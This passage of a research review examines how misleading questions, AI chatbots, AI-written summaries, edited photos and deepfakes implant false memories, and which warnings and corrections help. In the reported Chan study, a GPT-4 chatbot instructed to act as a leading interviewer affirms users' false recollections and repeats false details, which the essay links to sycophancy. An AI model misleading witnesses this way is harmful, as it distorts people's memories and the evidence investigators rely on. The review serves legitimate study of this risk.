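| No questions (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are averages over the five details, so the 36.4% does not measure how many people accepted any particular one. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* nevertheless reports that about a third of those asked misleading questions recalled the car.

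On the first test, the written form raised false memories by about 0.6 standard deviations, a little less than the average in the fifty-year meta-analysis, and the GPT-4 chatbot raised them by about 1.2. The difference between the form and the scripted chatbot could be due to chance, so there is little evidence that people were easier to mislead just because they thought they were talking to an AI. The GPT-4 chatbot's comments seem to have made the difference, since they repeated the false detail, added to it, and told people that the evidence supported it. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Zaragoza and others in which confirming feedback increased false memories in witness interviews. No group in their own experiment received the same comments from a person or from a script, so it is unknown whether a human interviewer would have done as much harm.

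Chan and colleagues connect the result with sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users. Sycophancy describes the reply about the camera but not the one about the tattoo, where the chatbot contradicted a user who was right. Its instructions made it behave like an interviewer who wants a particular answer. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot set up this way can mislead witnesses, but much weaker evidence about one set up to interview them fairly.

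The researchers emphasise that the GPT-4 group's false memories lasted, since the rate barely changed over the week. But the control group's rate nearly doubled, even though nobody had asked its members a leading question and they had encountered the false details only in the first memory test. Some may have remembered the car from that test and thought they had seen it in the video, which would be a source monitoring error. Others may have forgotten more of the video and become more willing to guess yes.

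The GPT-4 group's lead over the control group shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. Its lead over the written-form group shrank from 15 points to 8, and a lead of 8 points could be due to chance. The finding that a GPT-4 interviewer misleads people more than a form does is therefore well supported only for about the first half hour.

People were also not very sure of their false memories. The researchers scored confidence from 0 to 3, by how far an answer lay above the middle of the scale. On the first test, false memories averaged 1.02 in the GPT-4 group and 0.48 in the control group, while true memories averaged more than 2 in every group. A week later, the GPT-4 group was still more confident in its false memories than the control group was, averaging 1.12 compared with 0.68.

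The researchers found that people with less experience of chatbots accepted more false details, but so did people with more experience of AI in general. They offer an explanation for each finding, but the two explanations are hard to reconcile. How trustworthy the AI seemed to people made no reliable difference.

### False details in chats and summaries

A 2025 experiment, *Slip Through the Chat*, tested 180 participants' memory of articles about a shoplifting case in Britain, the funding of drug development, and Thai politics after the 2023 election. The control group went straight from reading to the test. Two other groups first read an AI-written summary, which was accurate for one group and contained some false points for the other. The remaining two groups first discussed the articles with a chatbot, which either kept to the facts or mixed in false points.

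PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes the test, which had 15 questions about whether a particular point had appeared in the original article. Ten were about key points and five were about the misinformation, and people could answer yes, no or unsure. Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot had 2.92 times as many false memories as the control group. The misleading summary increased false memories much less.

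Older findings suggest that the chat would mislead people more than the summary. Zaragoza and Lane's misleading questions misled people more than their written accounts did, and a person in a conversation has to read each false point closely enough to reply. However, a chat may take longer than a summary or repeat its false points more often, and either could explain part of the gap. The exact ratio is also uncertain because each group had about 36 people.

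The participants also made a different kind of error from a witness's. They had not seen the events themselves and were judging which of two texts a claim came from, and two texts are easier to confuse than a text and a scene.

### Summaries of an accident

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) reused the stop and yield signs from the 1978 experiments. They made two 25-second animated clips with the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. The clips are nearly identical, but the junction has a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other.

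The researchers first tested what mistakes AI systems make when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for a factual, neutral summary of each clip, at least 300 words long and without speculation. Each system summarised each clip five times, and SmarterArticles gives the results for the 20 summaries.

| Problem | Summaries affected |
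|---|---|
| Did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian | 19 of 20 |
| Got minor details wrong | 18 of 20 |
| Got critical details wrong | 13 of 20 |
| Added things that were not in the clip | 12 of 20 |

Every summary contained between 7 and 21 mistakes, and on average the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. Some added extra vehicles and pedestrians, and one stated that the pedestrian did not enter the road. Two animated clips and one prompt are too few to establish a general error rate, and one of the two systems was a lightweight model from 2025. The results still show that fluent summaries from widely available products can omit the main event.

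In the second part, 331 people watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one. They then answered 12 two-option questions. Of the 328 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. If the summaries made no difference, a gap that large would occur less than one time in a thousand.

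The researchers, not ChatGPT or Gemini, introduced the wrong sign. They edited AI-written summaries, replacing the sentences about details that differed between the clips with AI-written sentences from other summaries. The experiment therefore measured what happens when a summary gets one plausible detail wrong. The systems' most consistent errors were omissions, which may affect memory differently. Someone who saw a car knock a person down would probably notice that the summary left it out, whereas many viewers barely take in the sign.

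Every group received a summary, and the accurate one supplied the answer, so the gap of 39 percentage points overstates the harm, as in the first 1978 experiment. Suppose that 28 in every 100 people remember the sign, 39 don't remember it and go by the summary, and the other 33 guess. About 84 would then be right with an accurate summary and about 45 with a misleading one, as in the experiment. Without a summary, the 39 would also have to guess, and about 64 of the 100 would be right. On those assumptions, the misinformation effect is about 20 points, the same as in the 1978 experiment that had a control group.

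The misleading summary's effect could also be smaller. In the largest 1978 experiment, accuracy among people who had read nothing about the sign fell to 50% after two days. If accuracy for the clips also fell to 50% without a summary, the misleading summary lowered it by only about 5 points, and most of the gap came from the accurate summary raising it.

This example doesn't show that anyone lost a memory, either. SmarterArticles suggests that a wrong summary can overwrite what people remember, citing the 96.6% of participants who correctly recalled whether the scene took place by day or at night. But a person can know that it was daytime without having noticed the sign. The test also offered the suggested sign as one of its two options, so McCloskey and Zaragoza's objections fully apply to it.

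The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that people accepted the false details equally often in both cases, and that their trust in and familiarity with AI made no difference. If the groups were of equal size, about 80 misled people saw each label, so the study could have missed a difference of less than about 15 percentage points. The result rules out the idea that people simply disregard a summary once they know an AI wrote it. The study did not test whether AI-written text misleads people more than human-written text, because only the label varied.

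### Writing a statement with GPT

A witness may also ask an AI system to help write down what they saw. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of an apparent robbery in a convenience store. The video is confusing because a person in a helmet comes in, people fall down and a yellow liquid spills, but no weapon is clearly visible. Fifteen minutes later, the participants wrote a witness statement with the help of GPT-4.

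Thirteen people used GPT-4 without added instructions. The other 15 used a version that the researchers had instructed to follow an official guide to interviewing witnesses, asking open questions, such as what colour a vehicle was, and avoiding leading ones, such as whether it was red. An hour after writing, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video with yes, no or unsure. The average scores were 24.23 with ordinary GPT-4 and 24.20 with the guided version.

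The equal scores are weak evidence that the two versions affect memory equally. Someone guessing on every yes-or-no question would get about 25 right, so the test may have been too hard to show a difference. With so few people, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of about three points. Since nobody wrote a statement unaided, the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 helped or harmed memory.

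The groups did differ in how favourably they viewed the intruder in the video. On a scale from 3 (least favourable) to 21 (most favourable), those who used ordinary GPT-4 averaged 8.15 and those who used the guided version averaged 10.00. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unguided use may make judgments more emotional. But this was the only one of four subjective measures on which the groups differed reliably, and with four measures tested, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

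The experiment is more useful as a record of how people use such a tool. Some participants submitted a statement written entirely by GPT-4, while others wrote their own and asked it only to improve the language. Some users of ordinary GPT-4 asked it for details they might have missed, although it had only their own descriptions to work from. Any new detail it added would have been a plausible guess, such as a screwdriver in a repairman's toolbox.

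A witness who adopts such a detail may later have trouble remembering where it came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people came up with ideas and then elaborated on them, with or without AI at each step, and were tested a week later. When they worked without AI throughout, they correctly identified the source of 92.4% of the ideas. When they elaborated unaided on the AI's ideas, they got only 37.7% right, so they apparently took most of those ideas for their own. When they used AI at both steps, the figure was 79.3%. This suggests that the main difficulty comes from mixing one's own work with the AI's, as a witness does when drafting a statement with GPT-4 and then rewriting it. But the participants were recalling the source of ideas, not events they had seen.

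### What AI adds to an old effect

Most of these results are what earlier research would predict for a misleading person or document. In a 2023 experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, a social robot that gave people wrong information before a memory test misled them about as much as humans did. AI summaries containing false information mislead people whether they attribute the summaries to a machine or a person. The comments that made the GPT-4 interviewer so effective at misleading people are also a known fault of human interviewers.

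The unintended errors are a more important change. In the classic experiments, the researcher chose the false detail, but when an AI summary contains an unintended error, neither the reader nor the company that sells the software knows which sentence is false. Organisations often rely on a person to check what an AI system has written, but Sim and colleagues point out that reading the draft can change the memory the person is checking it against. An officer reviewing a draft report would probably notice a missing collision but miss a wrong road sign. People also turn to summaries when their memory is hazy, which is when they are least able to notice a mistake. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards for this situation in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*.

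The fluency of AI-written text may also matter, though the evidence is indirect. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, found that people scored higher on knowledge tests after reading AI-written summaries of historical events than after reading expert-written blog posts or Wikipedia articles, whether or not they knew an AI had written the summaries. If a text is easier to learn from, its errors should be easier to learn too. Testing this would mean giving witnesses the same false detail in an AI-written account and in a human-written one.

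A human interviewer with a mistaken idea can pass it on to a handful of people, while one chatbot could put the same false premise to everyone who saw a crime. This matters more to investigators comparing witnesses than to any single witness, because investigators usually treat agreement between witnesses as a sign that they are right. If ten people have read the same faulty summary, their agreement about the yield sign may be no better evidence than the summary.

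## Warnings, labels and corrections

The simplest remedy for a faulty summary or an altered picture is to warn people that it may be wrong. A pre-warning comes before the false information and can make people compare an account with their own memory while they read it. A post-warning comes after the false information but before the memory test, so it can only affect how people search their memories and which answers they give. How much a post-warning helps depends on why people would otherwise answer wrongly.

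| Why a misled witness says "screwdriver" | What a post-warning can do |
|---|---|
| They remember a hammer but trust the written account more | Remove the reason for trusting the account |
| They read about a screwdriver and think they saw it | Prompt them to check the source, if they still remember reading about it |
| The screwdriver comes to mind and blocks the hammer | Prompt a longer search, which may bring back the hammer |
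| They never noticed the hammer | Stop them reporting the screwdriver |
| The misinformation erased the hammer | Stop them reporting the screwdriver |

Higham, Blank and Luna (2017), in *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*, point out that if misinformation overwrites the original memory, no post-warning should help people retrieve it, however specific the warning is. If warned people do recall the hammer, some of their original memories must have survived.

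A higher score on a two-option test is not enough to show that a warning has restored a memory. In the invented hammer example, misled people scored 55% and controls 70%, although no one had lost a memory. If a warning made the misled people guess instead of choosing the screwdriver they had read about, their score would return to 70% without anyone regaining a memory. Recall tests, in which people name the tool themselves, give better evidence.

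### Before or after the misinformation

Early results favoured warnings given beforehand. In a 1982 experiment, people warned that an inexperienced police cadet had written a report read it more slowly. According to Blank and Launay's *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (2014), the warning helped only people who received it before reading, and even they were misled to some extent.

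Eakin, Schreiber and Sergent-Marshall found in 2003 that post-warnings can work, but only for some false details. They gave people either a general caution or a hint with each question, such as that the tool was not a wrench. Both warnings reduced the misinformation effect when people had read the false detail once, in a written account. Neither helped when people had also had to pick out the false detail on an extra test before the final one. This fits the competition account, since knowing that the tool was not a wrench does little to help someone who can't think of any other tool. Loftus and colleagues cite more recent work in which both kinds of warning helped with false details that came easily to mind, so the limit may not be general.

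Karanian, Rabb and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting memory from misinformation*, compared warnings given before misinformation with warnings given after it. They showed 81 people a silent video of a crime, tested their memory of it, played them an audio account with some false details and then tested them again. One group was not warned about the account, another was warned before hearing it, and a third was warned afterwards. Across all groups, people were right about 81% of the details the account had described correctly, 64% of those it had mentioned neutrally and 53% of those it had got wrong.

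Each warning raised accuracy on the false details by about 15 percentage points. The timing had no reliable effect, though with about 27 people per group, the researchers could have missed a modest difference. But warned people also became less confident about details that the account had described correctly.

In a second experiment, people took the final test in a brain scanner. They had watched the crime without sound and only heard the account, so the researchers could look for signs of which source they were drawing on. Warned people had more activity in visual areas and less in auditory areas than unwarned people, whether the warning came before or after the account. People with more visual activity were also less susceptible to the false details. Source monitoring predicts this pattern, although the activity could partly reflect an effort to picture the scene rather than a recovered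 memory of it. The method also requires the two sources to use different senses, so it would not work for a doctored photograph.

In a later experiment, described in *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, researchers scanned people's brains while they listened to the false account. People warned beforehand had more activity in visual areas, although the account was audio only, and those with the most activity there later did better on the false details. The researchers tentatively suggest that warned people were comparing the account with their memory of the video as they listened, which would be discrepancy detection.

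A warning also seems to work better when it comes soon after the misinformation. O'Donnell and Manley studied people who had recalled an event before hearing false details about it, because recalling an event first tends to make people easier to mislead. A warning given shortly after the false details protected them whether they took the final test straight away or 48 hours later, but a warning given 48 hours after the details did not. By then, people may no longer remember enough about where each detail came from to use the warning.

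### How much warnings help

Blank and Launay pooled 25 papers, published over thirty years, in which people received a post-warning immediately before the memory test. Eight of them allow a full comparison of how well people remembered the original details with and without a warning.

| | Control details correct | Misled details correct | Misinformation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 74.7% | 51.5% | 23.2 points |
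| Post-warning | 71.4% | 63.3% | 8.1 points |

By this measure, warnings removed about two thirds of the effect. Loftus and colleagues describe the reduction as "nearly half", which is too low. Blank and Launay also report that warnings left 43% of the effect, a figure they got by dividing the odds ratio with warnings (1.47) by the odds ratio without them (3.40). These odds ratios compare the odds of a right answer in the control and misled conditions. Since an odds ratio of 1 means no effect, dividing one by the other understates the improvement.

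People who were warned did about 12 points better on misled details and 3 points worse on control details. The smaller change could be due to chance, but other researchers have found that warnings can make people reject true details just because those details appeared in the discredited account. Echterhoff and others called this the "tainted truth" effect in 2007.

Warnings did nothing in some experiments and removed the whole effect in others, and Blank and Launay found few reasons for the difference. Warning people that the account might contain errors was not significantly less effective than telling them that it did. Discrediting the person who gave the account, for instance by saying that this person was the driver in the accident, had no clear advantage either. Telling people why the researchers had misled them worked best and left no reliable misinformation effect. But only three papers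 used this method, and its advantage was weaker in a more cautious analysis.

Warned people also accepted more false details on recall tests than on recognition tests, where they choose among answers or say whether an item is familiar. Blank and Launay thought this might be due to chance, because it was one of 14 such comparisons. However, Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, found a similar difference. They showed 309 people videos of four similar surveillance missions, then another witness's statement, which included false details about the first mission. A general warning made people less likely to accept the false details on a recognition test, but not when they described the mission freely or answered open questions.

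Investigators usually want witnesses to answer open questions, so this result is discouraging. It may apply mainly to people who have witnessed several similar events, because working out which event a detail belonged to is hard even without misinformation. Smołka and Rubínová also suggest that their warning was too general.

### General and specific warnings

Higham and colleagues tested how much a more specific warning adds. They showed 48 students 15 slides of a staged murder, each followed by a text with one false detail, such as a bungalow in place of a two-storey house. Before a two-option test, the researchers told all the students that the texts contained errors. For half of the students, they also printed the 15 questions about details the texts had misstated in red and the other 15 in green, and explained the colours.

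Students who received only the general warning did worse on details they had been misled about than on the others, while students who also received the specific, colour-coded warning did about equally well on both. Some of the second group may have recognised only "bungalow" and inferred from the red print that the other answer was right. But the specific warning again worked better in a second experiment, where people had to supply the answers themselves. The first experiment can't show whether the general warning was better than none, because every student received at least that warning.

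After the test, the students marked the questions on which they had noticed a conflict between slide and text. Both groups noticed 38% of the conflicts. When students with only the general warning had missed a conflict, they chose the false detail more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Higham and colleagues suggest that people who know some details are wrong, but remember only one version of a particular detail, assume that version is correct. A general warning may therefore help least with the errors people have not noticed, which are the ones most likely to mislead them.

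Specific warnings are rarely possible outside the laboratory. Researchers know which details are false because they invented them, but a police officer seldom knows what a witness has heard from other people. An officer who does know can take it into account without warning the witness.

### Undoing planted memories

Researchers who mislead people must normally tell them so at the end, so their studies can test whether corrections last. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) showed 373 people a video, gave some of them misinformation and interviewed everyone about a week later. Some people still endorsed the misinformation even though the researchers had explained the deception. In a second study with 439 people, a fuller explanation of the misinformation and how memory errors occur worked better than the usual one.

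Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) tried to undo false memories of whole childhood events without telling people which event was false. Their interviewers first encouraged the false memories over three interviews, using either mild or strong suggestion. The researchers then gave everyone two instructions, each followed by another interview. One reminded people that what feels like a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story, and the other explained that people reconstruct memories and can form false ones. These details come from the paper, *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, and from later summaries of the experiment.

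| Interviewing | False memories after the first interview | After the third interview | After both instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild suggestion | about 15% | 27% | about 15% |
| Strong suggestion | about 25% | 56% | about 25% |

A year later, after participants had learned the truth, the rate was 5%. The instructions and repeated interviews affected true memories less. The University of Portsmouth (2021), where one of the researchers worked, emphasises that the method did not damage true memories.

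The method reduced false memories to their level at the first interview, which was not zero because people had already heard the false story by then. Some people may also have withdrawn a memory because they thought a researcher who talked about false memories expected them to. Even so, the method could be useful to investigators because they can give the same instructions without knowing which memories are true.

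Training people about the sources of memories has not worked against every kind of suggestion. Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025), in *Trained but still tricked*, used the blind implantation method, in which people are told that they reported an event they had actually denied. Of 294 people, 15% came to believe in the false event and another 3.4% reported remembering it. Some then took an interactive training session about the sources of memories, while others did an unrelated task. The training made no reliable difference. Afterwards, 20.4% of the trained group had false beliefs and 5.1% had false memories, compared with 22.3% and 2.9% of the others.

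One possible reason is that asking "Did someone else tell you this?" helps only if someone else did. People in the earlier experiment could trace the story to their parents, but in this one the suggestion seemed to come from their own answers a week before. However, the experiment is a weak test of whether training can undo recollections, because only ten people had one before the training.

Similar teaching modestly improves memory for details. In *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024), Bücken and colleagues showed some people a video about how memory goes wrong. Those people were right about 64% of the details they had been misled about, compared with 59% for people who watched a video about musical instruments. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 62% and 56%.

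A correction may also change what people believe without removing the memory, as it did for nine people in the Irish mall experiment. Burnell, Nash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them* that such memories can still affect how people think and behave.

### Disclaimers and discredited sources

Nash's experiments with doctored photographs included people who could tell that the picture was fake. In the Olympic torch experiment, a third group saw the picture with the added riot police and placards, along with a written disclaimer that it was not genuine. In the two royal wedding experiments, a third group saw a deliberately bad edit. These groups' beliefs about the events shifted about as much as those of people who saw the convincing fakes.

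Axios' *Deepfakes and false memories* reports that pictures with disclaimers led some viewers to believe there had been more violent protesters and more arrests. That is a stronger finding than the torch result, where even the doctored picture without a disclaimer did not change estimates of arrests. The effects were small in every version, so the experiments could have missed a small reduction from disclaimers, but there is no sign that disclaimers removed the effects. A disclaimer gives people a reason not to treat the picture as evidence, but it does not make the scene less familiar.

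Labels on text have been no more effective. Naming an AI as the author did not protect people who read the accident summaries. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, found the same for a misleading AI-generated article in two experiments with 1,223 people in total, though they measured the article's influence on reasoning, not on memory of an event.

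Spearing and colleagues tested several countermeasures. A simple disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading, like those on real platforms, had no effect. A message shown before the article to lower trust in AI-generated information did lower trust, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Debunking the article's content afterwards reduced its influence, and only combining the message with the debunking removed it entirely.

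Debunking may have worked better because it dealt with particular claims, as the red questions did. People who merely trust AI less still have to decide whether a given sentence is wrong. But the message came before the article and the debunking came after it, so the experiments can't show whether the focus on particular claims or the timing mattered.

Reports that people first believe and later learn are false often keep influencing their reasoning, even when they remember the retraction. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), telling people about this tendency in advance reduced it but did not remove it.

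### Checking an AI-written police report

The police-report experiment that Spearing and colleagues published in 2026 included safeguards that went beyond a caution. The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, they read an AI-generated report, which was accurate for some and contained false details for others, then took memory tests and gave their views of the incident. The false details made participants' memory less accurate and changed how they saw the incident, especially among those who identified strongly with the police.

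The researchers tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report, and watching footage of the incident from an officer's body camera. They describe both as "largely effective" in the journal article and as giving "partial protection" in a conference summary, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026). Both descriptions imply that some of the harm remained.

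Searching for errors is a form of discrepancy detection, so it can catch only errors that conflict with something the reader remembers. Footage can show a detail that the reader never noticed or has forgotten. In the hammer example, it is the only measure discussed here that could show the reader the hammer. But it works only if the camera recorded the detail and the reader watches for it, and the reader may have turned to the report to avoid watching the footage.

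The participants had read about the incident instead of seeing it, so they were more like a supervisor or prosecutor than the officer who was there. The officer might remember more detail and so notice errors more easily, but a busy officer might also check less carefully than a volunteer who has just been told to look for mistakes.

### What a label leaves out

Viewers can learn from a label such as "AI-edited" how someone made a picture, but not which part is false, or whether any part is. The same tools can add a smile to a bride or brighten a dark room, and someone who remembers the wedding only vaguely has no reason to suspect the smile in particular. Higham and colleagues' general warning left people similarly unsure which details to doubt, and the MIT experiment's label, "AI-enhanced image", was even vaguer.

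It would be more useful to tell viewers that the bride was not smiling in the original photograph. In a 1993 experiment by Wright, people who learned that a woman in the slides had eaten no cereal with her breakfast were hardly misled by an account that included it. Writing such a note requires knowing what changed. Editing software starts from the real photograph, so it could keep a copy or a list of the changes. A wholly generated video has no original, so the only correction is that the event never happened.

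Labels could also lead viewers to trust unlabelled pictures too much. The students in Higham and colleagues' experiment could safely trust the details in the green questions, because the researchers knew they were accurate. But a platform can label only the altered pictures it detects, so some unlabelled pictures may also be altered.

People can also forget a label and still remember the picture, because a label is information about a source, which tends to fade first. Suppose a wedding guest sees the altered photograph with its label. When a friend asks about the wedding a year later, the guest might picture the bride smiling but not remember the label, leaving the guest in the same position as someone who never saw the label.

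O'Donnell and Manley's results suggest that the best time to caution people is when they first see the picture, while they can still tell the two versions apart. Protection that lasts two days is encouraging, but people keep photographs for decades. A label inside the image would survive copying better than a caption and would reappear whenever someone looked at the picture, but it would not help someone recalling the event without the picture in front of them.

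## Does the laboratory effect carry over to synthetic media in ordinary life?

In the laboratory, researchers choose the false detail, make sure people see it and usually test them soon afterwards. In ordinary life nobody arranges any of this. For synthetic media to distort people's memories there, five premises have to hold:

1. False post-event information changes what people remember, and not only what they say.
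2. Pictures and videos do this at least as well as words.
3. People meet synthetic images of events they witnessed, or could think they witnessed.
4. They do not notice the falsehood, and nobody corrects it.
5. The resulting memories last and affect what people do.

The experiments support the first premise, although misinformation damages fewer original memories than the number of false reports suggests. They support the second in that pictures usually mislead people about as well as words do. The other three premises are about life outside the laboratory, and there is less evidence for them.

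The argument also covers two different cases. One is altering a person's memory of something they saw, such as a wedding, and the other is creating a "memory" of a public event that never happened. Yildirim, like many journalists, presents the MIT experiment on edited photographs and the Irish one on invented scandals as evidence of a single danger. But nearly all the research on correction and behavior concerns public events that nobody saw.

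### Do people meet synthetic images of events they saw?

Many people have seen synthetic images of public events. *What you see is not what you get anymore* lists several that spread widely, including pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and of an explosion near the Pentagon. The Pentagon picture briefly moved financial markets. Nobody witnessed the scenes in these pictures, but someone who saw the pictures could later remember the scenes as news.

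Deliberate deception is less common than such examples suggest. According to Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes*, most of the political deepfakes in a database at Purdue University were not meant to mislead. Some were absurd jokes, and others promoted a cause or flattered a candidate. A joke that nobody could believe is unlikely to create a false memory. With the rest, the maker's intention does little to protect viewers from false memories, because a viewer who forgets where a scene came from will also forget why it was made.

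Most altered pictures of events people saw themselves come from their own phones and families. Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *I'm happy even though it's not real*, asked 12 people in Australia to bring personal photographs about one, five and ten years old and edit them with a generative AI tool. Participants cared more about matching how the moment had felt than about accuracy. Most thought it was wrong to alter a face because that affected the person's identity, but were happy to change the surroundings.

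That preference may not be safe. In the MIT experiment, videos with altered surroundings misled people almost as much as videos with altered people. Wu's participants also tended to rebuild older photographs slightly more, and those show the events that people remember least well. But the researchers interviewed these participants about the editing and did not test their memories.

People who edit a picture know at first what they changed, so the risk begins when they forget. In The World's *AI may be messing with our memories*, the neuroscientist Tim Requarth describes a friend who made an AI video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore. Later the friend felt a "tug of memory" of the climb, although he had never been there. Requarth's explanation is that a person makes such a video once but may watch it many times, so the memory of making it fades while the scene grows more familiar.

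Source monitoring would predict this, but one friend's passing feeling is weak evidence, and he evidently still knew that he had not made the climb. A proper test would have people make videos of themselves doing plausible things, such as visiting a nearby town, and ask them months later where they had been. The third premise is well supported for public events. It is plausible for private ones because the tools are in ordinary photo apps, but Wu and colleagues point out that very little research has examined how people use them.

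### Remembering news that never happened

In the week before Ireland's abortion referendum in May 2018, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues showed 3,140 people six stories about the campaign (*False Memories for Fake News during Ireland's Abortion Referendum*, 2019). Four were true and two were invented, and each had a short text and an unaltered photograph. In one invented story, a campaign had to destroy 25,000 posters because it had bought them with American money. In the other, a campaigner made an inflammatory remark about a sexual assault trial. Everyone read one invented story about each side.

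Of the participants, 48% said they remembered at least one invented event, and 37% said they remembered seeing or hearing about it. Participants could also say that they believed an event had happened but did not remember it, and 63% said they either remembered or believed at least one invented event. On average, people remembered 32% of the invented stories they read and 56% of the true ones.

Some participants may have been remembering something real. Foreign interference had been in the headlines for weeks, so a person could have heard about foreign money and connected it to the posters. Several people who commented on the second invented story wrote about the trial, which did take place, so Murphy and colleagues left that story out of their later analyses. Others added details of their own. One man wrote that the posters should not have been burned, although the story did not mention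 burning.

People were more willing to accept a scandal about the other side. Among those planning to vote Yes to legalising abortion, 54% remembered or believed the poster story about the No campaign, compared with 38% of No voters. When the story was about the Yes campaign, the figures were 40% for No voters and 30% for Yes voters. By the article's formula, someone with the average score of 7.6 on a ten-word vocabulary test had about 2.7 times the odds of remembering the story if it suited their beliefs. The article also reports that people were 14 times as likely to remember such a story, but that figure is the odds ratio for someone who scored zero on the test.

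False memories were rarer in a study that Ciara Greene and Gillian Murphy ran with the same method in May 2020. Each participant read two of four invented stories about COVID-19. According to *Individual differences in susceptibility to false memories for COVID-19 fake news*, 23% falsely remembered at least one. Only 6% of those who read that chilli peppers might slow the virus remembered that story, but 26% remembered the story that the makers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, a company known for misusing personal data. Participants rated the app story about as truthful as the real ones. The rate seems to depend on how well a story fits what people already expect.

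The referendum result may not reflect party politics alone. Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *False memories for true and false vaccination information*, found that people more often remembered stories that agreed with their views on vaccines, whether the stories were true or invented.

As in the film-remake study, some people may have said yes only because a story sounded plausible. The rates are better read as the share of people who will claim a memory when prompted by a plausible story than as the share who now have a vivid false memory.

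### Do people notice the falsehood?

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, concluded that people can't tell the two apart even when they know the face. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), viewers found videos made from a still image the easiest kind of AI video to identify, so people may recognise animated family photographs. But knowing that a photograph has been animated does not tell them whether someone edited it first.

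People can also notice that a story is false from its content, but whether they do depends on whether anyone asks. In the 2025 experiment in which a student's homemade deepfakes accused Irish politicians of invented scandals, only about 14% of participants guessed that the researchers were studying misinformation, according to PsyPost. Once the researchers raised the possibility of false stories, between 76% and 78% identified the fake, but 33% also picked a true story as fake.

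Warned participants in the referendum study did worse. They labelled 47% of the invented stories as fake, along with 19% of the true ones. Of those who had said they remembered the poster story, only 31% then called it fake. Murphy and colleagues interpret the other 69% as having robust false memories. But some of these people may have believed a plausible story rather than remembered it, and the warning was mild, since participants were told only that some of them had seen fakes.

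Direct corrections work better. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 people 20 false headlines with AI-generated pictures and 20 true ones with real photographs. People tended to believe false headlines more when they found the pictures realistic. After the researchers labelled each headline true or false, average belief in the false ones fell from 4.1 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and headlines with realistic pictures were no harder to correct. Every participant saw the labels for all the headlines within the hour, though.

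A video can still have some influence on people who know it is fake. In the second of three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), 275 Americans watched a secretly filmed video of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. Some saw an actor deliver the lines, and others saw a deepfake with a different face. In a control version, slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

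| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed about three fifths of the deepfake's influence. Many participants relied on the confession even though they accepted that the video was fake. Because the official was fictional, some may have assumed that the confession was meant to be true within the story, which Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule out. The experiment also measured judgments of guilt, not memory. Petrova (2026) describes a similar result in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, where fact-checks did not fully restore politicians' reputations.

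Corrections mostly concern public events. A journalist may establish that there was no explosion at the Pentagon, but nobody checks whether a bride smiled at her wedding. Viewers of private pictures have to rely on their own memory of the event to notice an error, and the people most likely to go back to an old photograph are those whose memory has faded. The fourth premise is therefore stronger for family albums than for news.

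### Do the memories last?

The best evidence on how long the memories last comes from people who had already been told the truth. At the end of the first session of the COVID-19 study, the researchers showed participants both invented stories again and explained what was false in each. A week later, Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, questioned 1,547 of them again and showed everyone all four invented stories.

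The average rate of false memory fell from 12% per story to 7.25%. Much of the drop came from the two stories that were new to each participant, which averaged about 5%, perhaps because people had become more wary. The stories the researchers had already corrected still averaged about 9%. Of the people who had first reported remembering a story, 22% to 26% did so again, depending on the story. Greene and Murphy did not count anyone who named the first session as the source, but some of the others may have been remembering that session without realising it.

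After a second correction, between 18% and 25% of participants, depending on the story, said they remembered it but did not believe it. The contact-tracing story was the most persistent, and 11.5% both remembered and believed it.

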